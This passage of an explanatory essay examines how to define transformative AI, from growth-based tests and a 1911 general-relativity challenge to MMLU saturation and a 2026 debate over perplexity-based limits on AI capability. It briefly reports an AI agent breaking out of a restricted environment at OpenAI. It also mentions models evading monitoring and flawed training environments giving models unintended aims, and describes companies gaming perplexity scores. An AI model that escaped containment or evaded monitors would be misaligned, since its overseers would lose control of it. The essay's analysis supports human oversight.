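A single country can meet it without the kind of transformation he had in mind. Guyana's economy grew by about 63 per cent in 2022 because companies had started pumping oil offshore. One oilfield cannot make the whole world grow that fast, but world output could still soar while most people's lives hardly changed if machines were mainly building more machines.

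The opposite error is also possible. Conventional statistics missed most of the fall in the price of light, and might similarly miss much of what AI contributed. If AI cured most diseases but doctors still needed ten years to test each cure, growth might never approach 30 per cent. Damien Sullivan's economist would have had the same trouble, with only a modest rise in GNP to record.

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI without fixed numbers, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a definition that did not depend on how the technology worked or whether it resembled a human mind. An AI that could do only scientific research would qualify if the research changed the world enough.

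Disagreements about the two revolutions carry over to his definition. Farming mainly increased the number of people, while industry made them richer, so a change could be comparable to one and quite unlike the other. Smith, Malthus and Ricardo lived through the start of the industrial revolution and did not recognise it, so we might not be able to tell if a similar transition had begun in 2026.

In 2020 Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra made his definition easier to check by translating it into a tenfold acceleration of world economic growth. But Britain's economy grew only modestly while coal was removing the limit that land had set on energy, so a test based on growth could have missed the Industrial Revolution, which Karnofsky had chosen as his standard.

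### Examinations for machines

Other criteria concern what a machine can do, regardless of its effect on the economy. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test for artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He would train an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915.

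The test suits the dispute over the Riemann proof because Klainerman argued that AI proves theorems but has not shown that it can invent new concepts, and general relativity required a new concept of gravity. Most of what the theory drew on was available in 1911. Einstein had noticed that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts.

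Because everyone knows the right answer, an examiner could easily give it away. Asking the system to describe gravity with curved space would supply much of the solution. If the system proposed a thousand theories and a physicist picked the correct one, the physicist would have done part of the work. A fairer rule would require the system to choose one theory itself, perhaps by checking its candidates against Mercury's orbit.

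A failure would be hard to interpret too. People had written far less by 1911 than modern systems learn from, so even a capable system might fail for lack of text. Einstein also took eight years after his first insight, and almost no other physicist of the time found the theory, so a machine could fail and still be as capable as most physicists. Passing also wouldn't show that a machine could run a laboratory.

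Past tests have often misled the people who set them. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov but could only play chess. Because Hofstadter had written down what else he expected of such a program, others could learn from his mistake.

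General knowledge was a similar case. MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020, covers 57 subjects from law to medicine, and its designers estimated that experts in each subject would together score just under 90 per cent. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent that year, compared with 25 for random guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4 per cent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 in 2025. AI companies stopped reporting the scores soon afterwards, presumably because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors and nobody can score much above 93 without cheating.

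Google announced in December 2023 that its Gemini Ultra model scored 90.0 per cent on MMLU and was the first to beat the experts. Someone who had chosen "better than the experts on MMLU" as a threshold in 2020 would have had to say that AI crossed it in December 2023, though there was no obvious break at that point. The test also could no longer measure progress soon after systems reached that level. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve.

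### A limit written in perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure that does not run out of questions so quickly. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most methods in modern AI simply harness the intelligence that comes from this process. He proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

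perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The exponent is the model's loss, so perplexity and loss contain the same information, and lower values of both are better.

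Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, which companies usually keep secret. He suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specified milestone. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people".

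Perplexity cannot show how a machine's abilities compare with people's. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By this measure, machines surpassed us before ChatGPT existed, when they could not reliably multiply two four-digit numbers. A limit based on perplexity would therefore also need a rule for converting perplexity into a lead over human ability.

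Nobody has such a rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but that the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. A model with excellent perplexity could pass or fail that test.

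The human side of the comparison can also change. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying the limits can rise "as human capabilities grow". If he means what people can do without AI, the limits will rise slowly. If he includes what they can do with it, each new model makes people more capable and so helps to justify a higher limit for the next one. Similarly, whether we count as posthuman to people in 1900 depends on whether a laptop's arithmetic belongs to its user.

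Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That describes the statement fairly as it stands, because no company could yet break it. However, companies could use Pachocki's scores as a scale for setting a limit.

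### More capable at the same perplexity

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss covers only the first stage of training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and their developers reward good results.

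Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a combined index of capabilities. His figures appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives two of them as well:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
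| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period. On OpenAI's graph, perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Perplexity has improved rapidly again since GPT-5.3.

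In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would leave out. He compared open-weight (freely downloadable) reasoning models whose first stage of training had produced the same perplexity. Newer ones scored higher, and their scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the result holds for other models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it would hold, especially if the later stages of training were the only way companies could improve their models and they put all their effort there.

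Kaplan expects them to do that, and thinks it could be dangerous. 凤凰网科技 reports him saying that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on the safer stage of training could push companies towards the stage more likely to give a model aims its developers did not intend.

Companies could also make their scores look worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so gives it a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the text would make the model's perplexity infinite, and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether subtler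 changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, count as cheating.

Even honest companies can get different scores because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a sentence the same probability, e⁻²⁰. A model that divides it into ten tokens has a perplexity of e², or about 7.4. One that divides it into eight has a perplexity of e^2.5, or about 12.2, although it predicted the sentence equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily test every company on the same text.

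Another difficulty is that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. No model can predict text perfectly, because the earlier text does not fully determine what a writer will write next. Suppose the lowest possible loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, is 1.5. A fall from 2.7 to 2.6 removes a twelfth of the avoidable error, while a fall from 1.7 to 1.6 removes half. The two falls look the same on a graph of loss, but the second may be a much bigger change.

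A limit meant to slow progress might even create a threshold. If companies went on finding better training methods but could not use them in larger models, the unused improvements would accumulate. When the limit rose, or someone broke it, capabilities could quickly jump to nearly where they would have been without it. People who had expected smooth progress would then see a sudden change caused by the limit.

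### Why agree on a crude rule

Even so, Larsen and colleagues support a limit on perplexity, though they would prefer other measures. They argue that a concrete number is harder to evade than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and that once a standard exists, people can improve it. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

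Companies using several measures would again need a rule for combining them. "Any one of these" is a sensible rule for a safety limit, although it worked badly for the forager. The forager's verdict had no consequences, so calling us posthuman too early did no harm. A company that stops training because of a false alarm loses some time and money, but one that misses a real danger may not be able to undo the result.

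Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, apply this reasoning to a different limit, one on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They accept that nobody can draw the boundary exactly, and would rather count some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up AI development. They also want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, even if they disagreed about how much each activity matters. Such a definition would be like the 500-metre line on the hillside, which marks no natural change but that anyone with a map can find.

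Companies already use some criteria of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify intolerable capabilities before any model has them, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. Developers can test for this capability by having novices attempt a simulated part of the task, some with the model and some without it, and comparing how often each group succeeds. The comparison is relative, but its baseline cannot drift because the developers measure both groups at the same time.

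Open Philanthropy, in a request for proposals on AI evaluations, notes that commitments to act if a model reaches a threshold suit people with a range of beliefs about AI progress. Someone who expects the threshold in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2060 can sign the same agreement, provided they trust the evaluations. Companies also have a reason to sign together, because a company that pauses alone can fall behind its competitors. In September, an AI agent broke out of a restricted environment at OpenAI, and the company stopped work on its strongest models for a time. Constantin quotes the company as saying it did so "at a real competitive cost".

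People who judge only afterwards avoid the embarrassments of a written criterion, mostly because nothing could show that they were wrong. Altman could say that we were inside the singularity, and later that we were on the eve of it, without withdrawing the first claim. People who judge later will also have grown used to the change, and some will have money or a reputation that depends on the answer.

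People who choose a criterion in advance may keep using it after it has stopped tracking what they cared about. They can reduce that risk by revising the criterion before the next results come in, giving their reasons, and continuing to publish results under the old version. Anyone can then see whether a company changed the criterion because it no longer worked or because the company's own model was about to fail it.

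Even Bostrom's admittedly arbitrary list helps in this way. In December 2026 there are fewer than a trillion people, nobody expects to live for 500 years, most people do not control what they sense, and psychological suffering is common. People can still disagree about whether an AI system's abilities count as its user's and about which other changes are comparable, but these disagreements are much narrower than the one about whether we are "in the singularity".
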